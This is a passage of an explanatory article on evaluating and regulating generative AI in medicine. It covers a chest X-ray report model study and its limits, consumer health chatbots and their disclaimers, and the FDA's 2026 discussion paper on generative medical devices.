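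AIRead's impressive result doesn't establish that it is better than a radiologist. Until February 2024, trainees wrote most of the hospital's reports. After that, a national strike left the senior radiologists covering emergency shifts on top of their usual work, and Lim and colleagues concede that this may have hurt the radiologists' performance. The grading was also imperfectly blinded, because graders could easily tell a 275-word report from a 5-word one. Both senior authors have positions at AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai. One of them, Saehoon Kim, has described the result more modestly than the paper does, as "on par with radiologists".

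The hallucination column also needs careful reading, because Lim and colleagues counted only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. An invented patch of pneumonia would count as a detection error instead. Clear writing did not indicate accuracy either. The graders rated the language of 88.0% of Lingshu's reports as good or excellent, yet the model had by far the most serious misses.

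AIRead detected 86.7% of the enlarged hearts seen on CT scans but only 15.5% of the emphysema cases. It reported lung opacity in 200 of the 257 patients whose CT scans showed it, and wrongly in 65 of the 221 whose scans didn't. None of the five models found any of the 10 cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs that can indicate tuberculosis. Some of these may be invisible on an X-ray, so even a perfect reader might have missed them. With only 10 cases, a model that found none could still have a true detection rate as high as 26%, the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of missing all ten.

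These comparisons also leave out the radiologist, who is supposed to check each draft. The error rate that matters to patients is therefore that of the final report. An earlier study of AIRead came closer to measuring this rate. Five radiologists read 758 X-rays, and AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that the drafts saved them an average of 14 seconds per image and helped them find more of certain abnormalities.

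Korean specialists were still cautious in 2025, when 20 chest radiologists assessed AIRead and another product on 60 X-rays from their own hospitals. They reached a positive consensus only for health screening, according to jryoungw's summary of the resulting position statement in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*. They considered the tools reliable for screening, and appropriate in hospitals where a radiologist validated every report. They did not reach a positive consensus for emergency rooms or intensive care, where a fast draft would be most useful and a missed finding most dangerous.

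### Health features in general chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and Anthropic followed four days later with Claude for Healthcare. Both let people connect their medical records and data from services such as Apple Health. OpenAI estimates that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It initially limited ChatGPT Health to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In July, CBS News covered the announcement of a dedicated health space in ChatGPT (*ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*).

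National Law Review's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that physicians used HealthBench to evaluate OpenAI's product for hospitals and clinics. It also describes the companies' consumer terms, in which OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended to diagnose or treat any condition, and Anthropic directs people to health professionals for personal guidance. Both companies disclaim liability for the accuracy of health-related answers.

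That wording has legal consequences. Nguyen (2026) points out in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns* that OpenAI might fall under FDA regulation if it had designed the product for diagnosis or treatment. But in use, it is hard to tell whether the product is diagnosing. A person who connects their blood results and asks why they are tired wants something very close to a diagnosis, and an answer like "your iron is low, which often causes this" more or less provides one.

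Images are the least clear part. The National Law Review's account says that ChatGPT Health stores uploaded files separately from other chats, but it doesn't specify whether those files include scans or photographs of symptoms. ChatGPT already accepts images, so people can show it a rash with or without a special feature. HealthBench tests written conversations, so it doesn't measure whether the model reads the rash correctly. The FDA's rule on image analysis concerns software *intended* to analyze medical images, and it is unclear whether that includes a general chatbot that analyzes whatever its users upload.

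Without a review before release, injured users must rely mainly on the courts, where the companies' disclaimers may weaken their claims. Nguyen mentions seven lawsuits in California over deaths and other harms that the plaintiffs blame on an earlier ChatGPT model, GPT-4o. These lawsuits concern emotional dependence and suicide rather than medical records, but they will help establish how much responsibility a developer has for conversations it did not plan.

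### Outputs that no test set can cover

If an X-ray report only stated whether each of 41 findings was present, testers could check each finding separately instead of trying all 2^41 (about 2.2 trillion) combinations. But a real report also describes size, position, severity and likely cause, and a model can get any of these wrong in a way nobody thought to test. Rare findings are also hard to test. Only one of Lim and colleagues' 478 patients had free air in the abdomen, a sign of a possible perforated bowel. At that rate, collecting 100 cases would take about 48,000 patients.

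The FDA acknowledged the problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices. FDA (2026) describes an approach inspired by the training of doctors, who pass exams and then work under supervision. A device would first take benchmark tests, and its maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* gives examples of what the tests might cover, such as whether the device recognizes an emergency, indicates uncertainty and stays within its stated purpose. To confirm the results, a maker might run the device silently in a hospital and compare its answers with what the doctors did before it influences care. Expectations would rise with the clinical importance of the output and the device's autonomy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled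 Medical Devices* (2026).

Comparing models with doctors is risky. An exam for doctors can test a small part of medicine because people who can answer the hard questions can nearly always answer the easy ones. Models are less predictable. GPT-5, for example, recognized overinflated lungs in an X-ray and then called the X-ray normal. Benchmarks for devices would therefore need to include easy cases and image ablation as well as hard questions.

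The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Suppose one report in 10,000 contains a dangerous error of a new kind. A test of 3,000 reports would have a 74% chance of containing none, while hospitals producing a million reports a year would have about 100. Monitoring can find errors that testing misses, but only if somebody recognizes them, and some patients will have been harmed by then. Kayla Cristales, an attorney quoted by MedTech Dive, suspects that the FDA will rely heavily on companies to report on their own products.

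The FDA has suggested that when a device is built on another company's model, the model's developer could give the agency confidential information in a "master file". OpenAI, for instance, could explain GPT's training to the FDA without revealing it to the device maker. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. Filing would be voluntary, so a developer with no interest in medical devices might not submit one.

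None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states explicitly that it proposes no rules and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt them. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers doubt that the agency has that power when a device can perform a doctor's duties. The industry was divided well before the paper appeared. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated review pathways. Comments on the paper closed in October, and there were hundreds of them, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

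The paper covers devices, so it leaves out the general chatbots that most patients use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. To do that, regulators would need a criterion other than intended use for deciding which products to review, such as the number of people who rely on them for medical questions. That criterion would easily cover ChatGPT, but it would also cover ordinary search engines.
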